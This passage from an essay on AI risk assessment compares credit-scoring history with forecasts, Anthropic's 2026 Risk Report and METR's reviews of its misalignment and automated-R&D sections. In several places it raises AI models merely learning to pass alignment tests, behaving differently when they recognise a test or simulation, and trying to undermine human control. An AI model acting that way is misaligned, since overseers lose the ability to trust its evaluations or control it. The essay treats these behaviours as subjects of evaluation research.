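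However, the misses are not independent. Todd explains that many of his forecasts were too low because he had assumed that progress would fall partway back to its slower pre-2024 trend. One such mistake can make predictions about mathematics, programming and revenue wrong at the same time. The forecasts also concerned abilities, sales and adoption, not harm. Having predicted the FrontierMath scores is some reason to trust a forecaster's views on the pace of progress, but much less reason to trust their views on catastrophe.

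Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI programs now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. He says it is unknown how far this skill extends to other kinds of question, such as what would happen if a certain party won an election. Predictions about regulation are also conditional, which is why the warnings that led to the 1974 Act were so hard to grade.

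### A present warning and its limits

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is much more detailed than the testimony of the 1970s. The company divided its argument about misalignment into claims that a critic could examine one at a time. It argued, for instance, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that the expected harm from the misalignment it already knew about was low. It also listed ways it could be wrong, including sudden changes in models' behavior as they grow larger. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

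The evaluation organization METR reviewed that part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the models was low. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, and they gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

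The reason for a rating matters as much as the rating itself. If a model is rated "low" because it lacks the ability to do serious damage, the next model may have that ability, and Todd's results suggest that such limits can disappear quickly. Good safeguards might keep working for longer.

Jurkovic and colleagues also disclosed that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, though it removed none. These limits do not make the conclusions wrong, but they help readers judge how thoroughly the conclusions were checked.

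In November METR published two further assessments, with much greater access to the company's data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. METR's staff had seen much more evidence than they had for the October review, but the public could check less of it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

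Even with better access, the risk of losing control of AI would be difficult to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of this risk "nascent". Companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to pass them. Lenders can count missed payments, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Many researchers and industry leaders nevertheless consider the risk urgent enough to justify slowing development before anyone can measure it reliably.

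### Lessons that might carry over

The credit record gives some reason to favor warnings that explain how a harm would happen over those that say only how large it would be, because other people can test the explanation. Forecasters were fully right about the mechanism in only three of the twelve cases. But the Federal Reserve could test whether scores worked by detecting race without knowing how large the racial gap would be in future. Researchers can similarly test the claim that AI models behave differently when they recognize a test, but they have no way to run an experiment on a 10% chance of catastrophe that comes without an explanation.

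The advice to ask what a new system replaces has stronger support. Several kinds of evidence show that loan officers could be less accurate than software, less fair, or both. Anyone evaluating a hiring program should therefore test the managers it would replace as well as the program. Asking what a system replaces helps less when the system does something people were not doing before. Credit scores, for example, made it practical to sell expensive loans to people lenders would otherwise have refused. An AI agent that can search for security flaws in thousands of companies at once has no obvious human predecessor, so the proper comparison is with not releasing it.

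It also makes sense to watch for harm from expanded use. Lenders first used credit scores to approve loans, then to set prices and sell loans, and insurers and employers began using credit files too. A test designed for the original use would have missed most of the resulting problems. But the subprime crash was one episode with several causes, including falling house prices and weak checks on income, so it cannot show that expanded use generally leads to disaster. It does justify retesting an AI model when its owner gives it new powers, such as permission to spend money.

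The need for records of rejected cases depends less on how many examples history provides. Lenders cannot observe how the applicants they refuse would have repaid, and this would be true even if every prediction about scoring had failed. The same gap will appear wherever a program screens people for jobs or housing, unless someone follows what happens to those it turns away. Accepting a random sample of rejected applicants can fill the gap, but nobody can do the equivalent with a possible catastrophe. Researchers have to rely on near misses and simulated dangers, and a model that detects the simulation may behave differently than it would in a real emergency.
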